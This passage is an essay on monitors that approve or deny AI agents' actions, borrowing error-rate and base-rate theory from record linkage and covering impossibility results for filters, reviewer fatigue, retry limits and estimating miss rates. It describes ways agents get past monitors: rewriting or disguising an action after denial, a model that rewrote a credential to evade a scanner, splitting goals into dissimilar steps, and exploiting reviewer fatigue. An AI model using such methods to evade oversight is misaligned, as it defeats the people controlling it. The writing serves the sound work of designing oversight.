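*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme example, a one-way permutation, which scrambles a string of bits and is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled string contains the same information as the original, since only one original could have produced it. Anyone with the original can quickly work out whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones. If one-way permutations exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no efficient program given only the scrambled string can do noticeably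 better than guessing.

Converting content to a canonical form can therefore help a real monitor by doing work that the monitor would otherwise do badly. Standardising names and addresses helped the fuzzy methods in Allen and Hatfield's test in this way. But this requires a canonical form that can be computed, and preprocessing cannot compute one for encrypted content without the key.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

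Each threshold gives a monitor one false positive rate and one miss rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a trade-off curve. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along this curve, so one error rate falls and the other rises. Better evidence, or better use of the same evidence, can shift the curve so that the monitor misses less at the same false positive rate.

Fellegi and Sunter drew a curve of this kind in the appendix to their 1969 paper. They called pairs of error rates above it inadmissible, because some other rule could decide every case with fewer errors. They also considered how to choose between two sets of comparisons, for example one that records only whether surnames agree and one that also records which surname it is. The better set leaves fewer record pairs undecided at the same error rates. This choice can depend on the base rate, although their main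 theorem does not.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the same reasoning to monitors that approve an agent's tool calls. Any given body of information has a best possible error curve, and no rule, group of judges or added layer that uses only this information can get below it. Extra information may lower the curve and cannot raise it, but it helps only if it changes which errors are avoidable at the threshold the monitor uses.

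Most monitors are some way above their best possible curve, so they can also improve without new information. Several results from earlier sections look different in this light:

- Karne's looser threshold for WildGuard was a move along the curve.
- Allen and Hatfield's language models moved the curve, because they improved on the fuzzy methods in both error rates.
- Caper moved it by adding information about a command's effects.

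A change that lowers one error rate and raises the other is harder to interpret. Auto mode's second stage had this effect, and its extra computation might have achieved no more than a stricter threshold would. The normal curves allow a rough check. The first stage's error rates, 8.5% and 6.6%, correspond to a gap of 2.9 units. With that gap, a threshold strict enough to deny only 0.4% of harmless actions, as both stages together did, would miss about 41% of overeager ones. The two stages actually missed 17%, which suggests that careful reasoning made better use of the same input and improved the trade-off between the two errors. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set was small and the scores may not be normal.

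A curve also depends on the mix of items. Karne's training on harmful and harmless rewordings lowered the curve for indirect requests but made the guard worse on harmless questions with alarming words.

Ray adds that an ordinary trade-off curve assumes that the monitor's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes next. This assumption fails when an agent rewrites an action after a denial. Scores collected from agents running without a monitor may then give the wrong curve for monitored agents, so a designer has to test the agent and monitor together.

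### When the deciding fact is missing

No method can avoid every error in record linkage. For example, in a file that contains only names, nothing distinguishes one John Smith from another.

Johndrow, Lum and Dunson (2017), in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering*, calculated how much this matters. Their work arose from efforts to count deaths in conflicts such as the Syrian war, where several organisations collect names, dates and places from survivors' memories. They began with the easier problem of matching each person across two complete lists of the same population, where the names contain no errors and are the only field the lists share.

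If a name is unique, the linker gets it right. If n people share a name, the linker can only pair them at random. Each of the n has a 1 in n chance of a correct link, so on average exactly one is correct, however large the group is. The expected share of correct links is therefore:

number of different names ÷ number of people

For two John Smiths, two Jane Wangs and two Anna Rodriguezes, this is 3 ÷ 6, or a half. Using Census Bureau figures on how common first names and surnames are, Johndrow and colleagues estimated that a linker would match only 28% of the whole US population correctly. The chance of getting more than 29% right is below 1 in 10⁵¹, because luck averages out over so many names. They assumed that first names and surnames are independent, but some combinations are especially common, which would tend to lower the linker's accuracy.

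Errors in the records create a similar limit even when no two people have the same true value. Johndrow and colleagues imagine people whose true values are evenly spaced along a line, such as a scale of dates, and records that differ from those values by a normally distributed error. The best method assigns about 95% of records correctly when neighbours are four standard deviations apart, but only 38% when they are one standard deviation apart. With ten times as many people on that same stretch of line, the figure drops to 4%. These percentages assume that every true value and the standard deviation of the errors are already known, so better estimation cannot raise them.

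More fields can help, because two people with similar values in one field may differ widely in another. Johndrow and colleagues show that if the number of fields grows with the population, the precision of the records doesn't have to increase nearly as fast. In their simulations, an estimate of the total number of people could remain accurate even when most individual links were wrong. Data that could never establish what happened to a particular person may therefore still be usable for estimating a death toll.

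Steorts, Barnes and Neiswanger (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Graphical Record Linkage*, derive a limit for a model in which each field of a record is either a faithful copy of the person's true value or a random replacement. They apply Fano's inequality, a standard result about choosing among many possibilities:

chance of assigning a record to the wrong person ≥ 1 − (γ + ln 2) ÷ ln r

Here r is one less than the number of people, and γ is an upper limit on how distinguishable their records are. Only fields on which two people differ contribute to γ, and the more often the records distort those fields, the less they contribute. With about 10,000 people, the lower bound on the error rate is 92% when γ is 0 and 71% when γ is 2. When γ is above about 8.5, the bound is negative and gives no information. The bound is also loose. When γ is 0, the records don't help tell people apart, so a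 guess would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The bound can show that a linkage project is hopeless, but a project that passes this test may still fail.

A monitor faces the John Smith problem when the same command is authorised in one session and forbidden in another. Suppose agents propose to delete a folder called "archive" in 100 sessions, and the user has approved the deletion in 90 of them. A monitor that receives only the command cannot tell the 100 sessions apart. It can allow every deletion and miss ten unauthorised ones, or deny every deletion and raise 90 false alarms. If it decides at random, it will make a mix of both errors. A stronger model would do no better, because the command does not show whether the user approved it.

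Just as record linkage can compare an additional field, a monitor can read more of the session. If it also reads the user's messages, it can separate most of the 90 from the ten. Some errors may still remain. A user who asked the agent to "tidy up" may never have considered the archive, in which case no transcript contains the answer and somebody has to ask the user.

### What no program can work out

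A monitor may have all the relevant information and still be unable to reach the answer. Suppose a monitor could determine, for every program, whether running it would ever delete the project folder. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the folder. The new program would delete the folder exactly when P finishes, so the monitor could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

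Henry Rice generalised the argument in 1953. His theorem concerns properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but a monitor that is meant to ignore surface form has to answer the kind of question the theorem covers.

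Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's input and output. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this kind of result to observable behaviour, including the operations a program performs as it runs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly concludes that no finite list of forbidden programs can catch every program with a given observable behaviour, because infinitely many programs share it.

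*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this to filters on a language model's output, assuming that the model could produce any finite string. A perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every filter makes mistakes on infinitely many strings, because a designer could list and correct any finite number of mistakes to make the filter perfect. In that case, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

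Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem, which shows that a filter must make infinitely many errors, sets no minimum on the average error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a table of correct verdicts would in principle be a perfect filter. A filter could thus be right about every output that any model will ever produce and still be wrong about infinitely many longer ones. Such a table is impractical, though, because even an alphabet of 64 symbols allows more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, and somebody would have to know the correct verdict for each.

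### Filters with too little time or context

Two other groups looked for limits that still apply when outputs have a maximum length. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs, but acknowledges that real computers have finite memory and so fall outside the theorem. Its second result holds even when length is limited. It assumes that a model can write its output in any reversible code a user asks for, that a coded text counts as prohibited if its recipient can decode it into something prohibited, and that the monitor receives only the output, with no information about which codes the recipient knows. Any text could then stand for any other, so a monitor that had to be certain would have to permit either every output or none.

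The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but mostly because the monitor lacks information. Whether a text is prohibited depends on what its recipient knows, and the monitor has no access to that. The result also covers only what is possible, not how often it happens. A bus timetable could be a coded message, but the harm from allowing timetables depends on how many prohibited texts take that form. Glukhov and colleagues note that models may fail to follow complicated codes, and that the result does not cover a monitor that also reads the user's request. That request may contain the instructions for the code.

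*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies monitors with limited computing power. Its main theorem, about filters on requests, relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers. If such puzzles exist, one can build a language model and write harmful requests for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Only the model has time to uncover the hidden request. If the model and the user share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in a feasible amount of time.

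In a further theorem about output filters, Ball and colleagues start from any language model and construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by this measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, judging harm by this measure requires solving a puzzle that is too hard for the filter. That condition is reasonable for a complicated business plan whose damage emerges only after years, but it fits a leaked password poorly, because a recipient with an ordinary computer has to be able to use the password.

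Ball and colleagues prove that filters outside a model fail for some models. This is narrower than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. They concede that the model in the main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. The theorems assume that the filter is weaker than the model. This is realistic for guard models that use little compute and for the first stage of many cascades, but not for a second stage that runs a model as strong as the agent.

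The theorems also assume that the filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings. A probe such as He and colleagues' does, so it can use what the model has decoded without repeating the slow computation needed to solve a puzzle. This helps only while the probe can still detect the harmful meaning in the activations.

### What loosens the limits

These limits are strictest when a monitor must answer yes or no from the text alone. Few deployed monitors are this restricted, and each restriction a designer removes eases some limits more than others.

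A monitor that may leave a case undecided can keep both kinds of automatic error low. With the normal curves three units apart, it can deny items that score above 2.33 and allow those below 0.67. It then wrongly denies 1% of harmless items, wrongly allows 1% of prohibited ones, and leaves 24% of each group undecided. If the curves are only one unit apart, the monitor must leave 90% of each group undecided to keep the same error rates. Leaving cases undecided works well when the overlap is moderate, but when it is severe, someone else must decide nearly all of them.

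Rice's theorem also allows a checker that leaves some cases undecided, since it rules out only one that always gives the right answer. A program can prove that many commands are safe, recognise many others as dangerous and hold back the rest. As its title indicates, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* shows that some safe programs will always be among those held back.

More context helps when it contains the missing fact, as the user's approval does in the archive example. It helps less when the difficulty is computational. A monitor with a program's complete source code has all the information about what the program will do, but Rice's theorem still applies.

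Observing effects avoids much of that computation. No algorithm can always predict whether a program will delete a folder, but a monitor can easily recognise the request to delete it when the program makes one. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor which observes every action and can stop each one before it happens can perfectly enforce a rule against any specified set of actions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) says that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a rule. The two results are compatible because the second concerns predicting an action before the program attempts it, whereas the monitor in the first only has to check the action when it is attempted.

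Ray's example of an assistant that handles email and payments shows which rules suit this approach. A monitor can enforce a daily limit on transfers by keeping a running total, and it can block all messages after the user withdraws permission. It cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed, because the confirmation comes after the payment, and a completed payment cannot be taken back. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is difficult for a different reason. Someone or something has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and harmless and prohibited texts overlap even when the monitor observes the email perfectly.

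Restricting the forms an agent may use can make its output easier to check. *The Two Boundaries* states that Rice's theorem applies when agents can write programs in a general-purpose language and the rule concerns what those programs do. If an agent can use only a simpler language, an algorithm may be able to check everything it writes. For example, a company could replace the command line with a tool that deletes one file, identified by its full path. Glukhov and colleagues consider the strictest restriction, in which a model may return only outputs from a list approved in advance.

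Restricting a model or agent to fixed forms makes it less useful. A model that can give only approved answers is little more than a lookup table, and an agent that must delete files one at a time will struggle to clear a folder of 10,000 temporary ones. If one of its fields accepts free text, a fixed form also controls less than it seems to. A tool for sending email can require an approved address and limit the message's length, but the monitor still has to judge the message's content.

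## Where should the thresholds go, and who decides the doubtful cases?

Leaving doubtful actions undecided keeps a monitor's automatic errors low, but somebody then has to decide them. How many to leave undecided depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, how rare prohibited actions are and how often the reviewer is right. Record linkage has formulas that account for the first two, but it usually assumes that the reviewer is right.

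### Putting a price on each mistake

Fellegi and Sunter's theorem takes the two error rates as given. Later in the same paper they propose choosing the rates by cost. They set the cost of a correct decision at zero and add up the rest:

expected loss = share of pairs that match × (cost of a review × share of matches reviewed + cost of a missed match × missed-match rate) + share of pairs that do not match × (cost of a review × share of non-matches reviewed + cost of a false link × false-match rate)

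The best error rates are the ones that make this total smallest. The base rate, which the theorem could ignore, now affects the answer.

A monitor can do the same calculation one action at a time. Let P be the probability that an action is prohibited, given everything the monitor has found. Allowing the action costs P × the cost of a miss, on average. Denying it costs (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. If a reviewer never makes mistakes, reviewing costs only the reviewer's time, and the cheapest policy is:

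allow if P < cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

deny if 1 − P < cost of a review ÷ cost of a false alarm

review otherwise

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a review, 10 to a wrongful denial and 10,000 to a miss. The monitor should then allow actions whose probability of being harmful is below 0.01%, deny those above 90% and send the rest for review. If a review had a greater loss than a wrongful denial, the monitor should never ask for one, because denying the action would always have a lower expected loss.

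In *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, Block (2018) of Elections Canada, which keeps the national register of voters, states the linkage rule in terms of probabilities. The program rejects a pair if the probability of a match is below one tolerance, accepts it if the probability of a non-match is below another, and otherwise defers the decision. (The paper's formulas swap the names of the two tolerances.) If all the probabilities are correct, this is mathematically equivalent to Fellegi and Sunter's rule. Its advantage is that people can discuss a tolerance of 0.01% without knowing anything about match weights. Block complains that a weight threshold has no meaning outside the linkage process.

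The probability depends on the base rate, which Block estimates from the files. For example, two records for "Robert J Smith" and "Bob Smith" might have the same date of birth but different addresses. About 0.01% of pairs of different people share a typical date of birth by chance. If 0.1% of all pairs with similar names and different addresses share one, chance explains only a tenth of these, so about 90% are true matches. If the name were so common that only 0.02% of such pairs shared a date of birth, the probability would be 50%, even though the two records agree just as well.

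Elections Canada treats a false link as worse than a missed one. A false link can corrupt a voter's record or drop a legitimate voter from the list, while many missed links are easy to correct when more information arrives. Deferring doubtful cases would mean contacting voters, which Block considers unrealistic. Without that option, the agency can hold only one of the two error rates within its tolerance.

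For most monitors a miss is the worse error, but how much worse depends on the action. Making actions reversible can reduce the harm from a miss, but only if somebody notices the damage. Wu and colleagues tested a system that runs each command, shows the agent a summary of the changes and lets it undo them. On tasks with hidden damage, 35% of runs ended in harm, compared with 8% for Caper, which evaluates the effects before making them permanent. In 36 of the 102 runs the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent also could not take back a credential it had already sent.

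Higher stakes justify a lower threshold if the monitor can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues set some of their ambiguous tasks in low-impact settings, such as a development queue, and others in high-impact settings, such as a production queue. In the high-impact settings, auto mode denied 25% of unsafe actions, up from 12% in the low-impact ones, but it also denied 35% of safe actions, up from 9%. The denial rate therefore rose more for work that the user had authorised.

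### When prohibited actions are rare

Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a day, of which ten are prohibited. Its monitor denies 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of prohibited ones, the rates that Anthropic reported for the first version of auto mode. Every day it catches about eight prohibited actions, misses about two and denies about 4,000 harmless ones, so about one denial in 480 is correct. Catching all ten would raise that only to about one in 400. To make half of the denials correct without catching more prohibited actions, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.0008%, or one in 120,000.

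Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful software that watches computers for break-ins can be. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the software recognised every trace but also flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, though Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

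How much the 4,000 false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. If a person spent two minutes on each, reviewing them would take 133 hours a day. In auto mode, however, a denial goes back to the agent, and Anthropic says that a wrongful one leads to a single retry. Four thousand retries in a million actions is a small burden. Axelsson's argument is therefore a strong reason not to send every alarm to a person, but a much weaker reason to avoid automatic denials that the agent can recover from.

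The base rate also determines where to set a threshold on the scale of match weights. When one action in 100,000 is prohibited, the starting weight is −16.6. The table is for a monitor that can only allow or deny.

| A miss costs this many times as much as a wrongful denial | Deny if the probability is above | Deny if the weight of the evidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.6 |
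| 10,000 | 0.01% | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.0 |

The credential monitor described earlier denied anything above 10, which would suit a company that considers a leak 100 times as bad as a wrongful denial. At this base rate, an action with all three signals, which scores 18.9, has an 83% chance of being prohibited. An action that scores 5.8 because the agent disguised the credential has a chance of about one in 1,800. If a new model proposed prohibited actions ten times as often, every threshold in the last column should fall by 3.3.

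A threshold tuned on a test set full of dangerous actions can be badly wrong in ordinary use. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a monitor on 125 coding actions, 83 of them dangerous. The penalty was 1 for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a person. If only one action in 100,000 were dangerous, even a penalty ratio of 50 to 1 would justify denying an action only if its weight were above 11.

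### How reliable are the reviewers?

Fellegi and Sunter wanted to minimize the number of "possible links", the doubtful pairs left for a clerk to resolve, because each would need "expensive manual linkage operations". They did not model the clerk's mistakes. A clerk who looks up an original registration form usually has better evidence than the program had, but a person who approves an AI agent's commands often sees only the command and has dozens more to review.

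In Anthropic's 2026 study, an outside vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a prepared environment. At one point in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.) The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the overlap:

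| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to check everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

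Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Fatigue explains only part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not what the study measured, and this could have made them more careful. The published comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side stopped, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the result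 on fatigue convincing but pointed out that 11% still got through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

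The calculation of costs can allow for an unreliable reviewer by adding the harm that the reviewer lets through to the price of a review. With the costs used above, and a reviewer who approves every harmless action, the thresholds become:

| Share of prohibited actions the reviewer catches | Allow if the probability is below | Deny if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 90% |
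| 89% | 0.011% | 0.8% |
| 13.6% | 0.07% | 0.10% |

If the reviewer is perfect, the monitor should send nearly every doubtful action for review, but this middle zone almost disappears when the reviewer is as unreliable as the average tester, who approves six out of seven dangerous commands. In that case, the monitor should deny an action that is 50% likely to be prohibited.

Sending more actions for review can also make each review less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor escalated all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated only the most suspicious 64%, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and the testers' performance suggests that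 even a fresh reviewer would make mistakes. Still, the simulation shows how an outsider could exploit fatigue by generating routine requests, which is another reason to keep harmless actions out of the queue.

Asking users better questions may help more than expecting them to be more diligent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to files. According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of the rejected plans must have been turned down for quality rather than danger, but people evidently do read plans. *From Delegation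 to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

Reviewers may also disagree about the right decision. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might differ more or less than these simulated reviewers. Whether two records describe one woman is a question of fact, but whether an agent may install an unfamiliar package depends partly on how much risk its owner will accept. The owner has to set that limit in a policy before reviewers can apply it consistently.

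### Other ways to settle doubt

A slower or stronger model can take the clerk's place, as in auto mode's second stage, and can read a long session every time without tiring. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The other 720 went to a reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so a person faced three questions instead of 720. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions, but they warn that an agent hiding its purpose could write a request that looks harmless.

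More reasoning cannot resolve a doubtful case when a necessary fact is missing. If it is unclear what a command will do, the monitor can run the command in isolation and judge its effects, as Caper does.

If the doubt is about what the user wanted, only the user can resolve it. A request for confirmation works best when it is rare and names the consequence, such as "this will also delete the archive from 2019". The user's answer should apply only to what was asked. In Codex, a user can override a denial, but OpenAI limits the override to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still deny the retry. Anthropic is stricter about some actions. Its classifier never approves sending secrets or code to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

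The least disruptive response is to deny the action, give the reason and let the agent look for another way. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it received. Wu and colleagues describe an agent whose database update would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked the update, the agent backed up the database and ran only the part that the user needed. Because a wrongful denial then does so little harm, a monitor can use a low threshold for denial. It can also deny an action when the check itself fails. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does this when its server returns no verdict.

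None of these methods fully removes the need for people. Despite the results of its study, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with the results if such reviews are few enough that someone can take time over each one, but the study did not test reviews of that kind.

### When the agent tries again

Letting an agent try another way also gives it another chance to do the prohibited thing. If a monitor misses 17% of prohibited actions and every attempt is independent, then:

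chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − 0.83ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the monitor is 17% for one attempt, 43% for three and 61% for five. Both Claude Code and Codex interrupt the agent after three denials in a row, which would limit the chance to 43%.

Real attempts are not independent. If a monitor always misses the same 17% of actions and always catches the rest, retrying a blocked action achieves nothing. But an agent that has read the reason for a denial may change whatever triggered the denial, and its second attempt may have a better chance than its first. OpenAI's model did this when it rewrote a credential after a scanner stopped it. A designer has to measure the miss rate separately for second and third attempts to learn which case applies.

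An agent can also easily reset a count of consecutive denials by accident. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count, and an agent normally does some ordinary work between attempts. Both products therefore have a second limit. Claude Code stops after 20 denials in a session, and Codex after ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits catch an agent that is denied repeatedly, but they are loose. At a 17% miss rate, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed.

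The company could set the limits lower, but denials are common in legitimate work. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions in auto mode include one. Repeated denials may also reflect a single mistake, because a monitor that misunderstands a harmless task will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt. Adding the full 7.7 units of weight that the error rates imply for each denial would therefore count the same evidence several times. Counted this way, three denials would turn a base rate of one in 100,000 into odds of about 90 to 1 that the agent was doing something prohibited.

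### Linking a new action to one already denied

A count of denials doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. Three denials may be bad luck if the actions were unrelated, but if they were variants of one action, the agent is pursuing a result that the monitor has refused. Both companies tell the agent not to reach the same result by another route, but this works only if the agent complies. A monitor could also apply record linkage by comparing each new action with those already denied in the session. What follows extrapolates from linkage theory, and the numbers are invented.

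After a denial, the monitor stores a record of the action's target, effect and destination, and compares later actions with it field by field. Here m is the chance that a field agrees when the new action is another attempt at the denied one, and u is the chance that it agrees when the agent has moved on to other work in the same session.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
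|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same file, data or other object | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| The same kind of effect, such as deletion or publication | 0.95 | 0.20 | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| The same destination | 0.70 | 0.05 | +3.8 | −1.7 |
| The same tool | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of tool gets no weight because an agent often switches tools after a denial. The values of u have to be estimated from actions within the same session, and most of those involve the same project. Agreement on the project folder is therefore almost no evidence of a match, just as a shared address does little to distinguish a husband from a wife.

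Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do. Suppose Claude had then proposed to publish the same report on a different public site. The object and effect match those of the denied action but the destination does not, so the weights add up to 4.8. If one in ten actions after a denial is another attempt at the denied action, the starting weight is −3.2, and the probability that this proposal is another attempt is about 75%.

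This base rate is far higher than one in 100,000, which makes linking within a session much easier than detecting prohibited actions from scratch. The monitor also does not need blocking in the linkage sense, because a session that stops at 20 denials requires at most 20 comparisons per action. The monitor should also check actions that normally skip the classifier, such as the edits to the job list in Ji and colleagues' tests. A command that cancels a job and an edit that removes it from the list both name the same job, so linking on the object would connect them.

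Suppose the monitor recognises 80% of further attempts and stops them, whatever the classifier's verdict. If the monitor's errors are independent of the classifier's, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds falls from 61% to 28%. It cannot fall below 17%, because the monitor has no earlier attempt to link the first one to. The monitor would also miss a prohibited goal that the agent divides into dissimilar steps, and it would miss a second attempt in a new session unless the records carried over.

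The main danger is that the check would catch the safer alternatives that a denial is meant to encourage. The agent that backed up its database before updating it was still changing the same database for the same purpose. If the monitor denied every linked action, it would block many of the recoveries that keep denials from being very disruptive. Deleting a file may also be harmless after the monitor has denied the deletion of a neighbouring one, even though the two records look alike.

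Linking can also spread an earlier mistake. In the example of a million actions, 4,000 of the 4,008 daily denials are wrong, so a variant of a denied action is usually a variant of something harmless. A link shows only that two actions are probably the same, not that either is prohibited.

A link between a new action and a denied one should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatic denial. The monitor can use a slower model to compare the two actions and check whether the new one would bring about what the original denial was meant to prevent. If this check finds that the original denial was a mistake, the monitor deletes the record so that the false alarm doesn't affect the rest of the session. If the check confirms the denial, the monitor counts another attempt at that result, and allowed actions in between do not reset the count. The monitor should compare each new action with the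 original denied action, not just the latest variant, because a series of small changes can lead to an unrelated action.

A monitor should match approvals more strictly than denials. It can reasonably flag actions similar to one that was denied, because a mistake only leads to a second check. If it also extended a user's permission to similar actions, the user could lose files by mistake. OpenAI's rule that an override covers only the exact action is therefore right for approvals, though it would be much too narrow for recognising repeated attempts.

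## How can a miss rate be estimated when misses go unseen?

Thresholds, retry limits and the value of a reviewer depend on a monitor's miss rate, which is much harder to measure than its false positive rate. When a monitor denies a harmless action, the agent stops, the user may complain, and anyone who examines the action can see the mistake. When it misses a prohibited action, it allows the action just as it would a harmless one. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, the monitor wrongly denies about 4,000 and misses about two. Someone who reviewed 100 denials would find almost 100 false alarms, but would have to review about 50 million allowed actions to find 100 misses.

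Some misses come to light later, when a file turns out to be gone or a stranger uses a leaked password, but a count of these leaves out the misses nobody noticed. The UK AI Security Institute had this problem when it used a language model as a monitor to search records of AI models' work for cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, but they still treated its counts as lower bounds. This caution is sensible because the cases people find by hand are probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

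Record linkers have the same difficulty with missed matches. Winkler wrote in 2011 that very few matching projects estimate their error rates, although nobody can judge how useful the linked files are without those estimates.

### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct method is to have people check a sample of the decisions. Winkler advises taking most of the sample from pairs whose weights are close to a threshold, because most errors occur there when the weights are good. The linker then scales up the number of errors found in each range of weights. If people check one pair in ten in a range and find three missed matches, the estimate for that range is 30.

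Smith, Gammon and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage*, automatically linked the 2011 census of England and Wales to a follow-up survey and compared the results with links that clerks had already settled. The program made 619,458 links, of which 0.22% were wrong. It also rejected about four million of the pairs it compared, including 16,000 true matches, so it missed about 2.5% of the matches it examined. Missed matches were especially common just below the threshold.

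The precision of such an estimate depends much more on how many errors the clerks find than on how many pairs they read. Smith and colleagues calculate that clerks must find about 100 errors to bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. If one in every 250 rejected pairs is a missed match, a clerk would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen pairs to find that many, so it helps to concentrate on the pairs near the threshold.

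Concentrating the sample near the threshold is riskier for a monitor. Suppose a monitor has allowed a million actions, of which 1,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers check all 1,000 and find five prohibited actions. They also check 3,000 of the remaining 999,000, chosen at random, and find none. The best single estimate is five misses. But finding none in a random sample of n actions rules out only rates above about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is 0.1%, so the low-scoring group could still contain about 1,000 prohibited actions.

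Accidental variants often score just below the threshold, but a deliberate disguise may lower the score much further. Smith and colleagues never sample pairs that are very unlikely to match, such as a man's record and a woman's. This saves time in a census, but a designer who left out low-scoring actions would never discover the disguises that work best. The sample should also include actions that skip the monitor, like the project file changes that auto mode exempts. Reviewers can find more misses per hour by choosing actions by their consequences, such as those that deleted something or sent data outside, whatever they scored.

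Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If reviewers recognise only half of the prohibited actions in the sample, the estimated number of misses will be half what it should be.

### Calculating error rates from the weights

Fellegi and Sunter's theory can give estimates of both error rates without any checking. If the m- and u-probabilities are right, a linkage rule's false-match rate is the sum of the u-probabilities of the comparison vectors it links, and its missed-match rate is the sum of the m-probabilities of those it rejects.

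In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin checked how well the false-match calculation had worked in a 1986 test census of Los Angeles. The user specified a tolerable false-match rate, and the Census Bureau's program set the threshold accordingly. The observed rates are the shares of links that were wrong.

| Rate the user specified | Rate observed |
|---|---|
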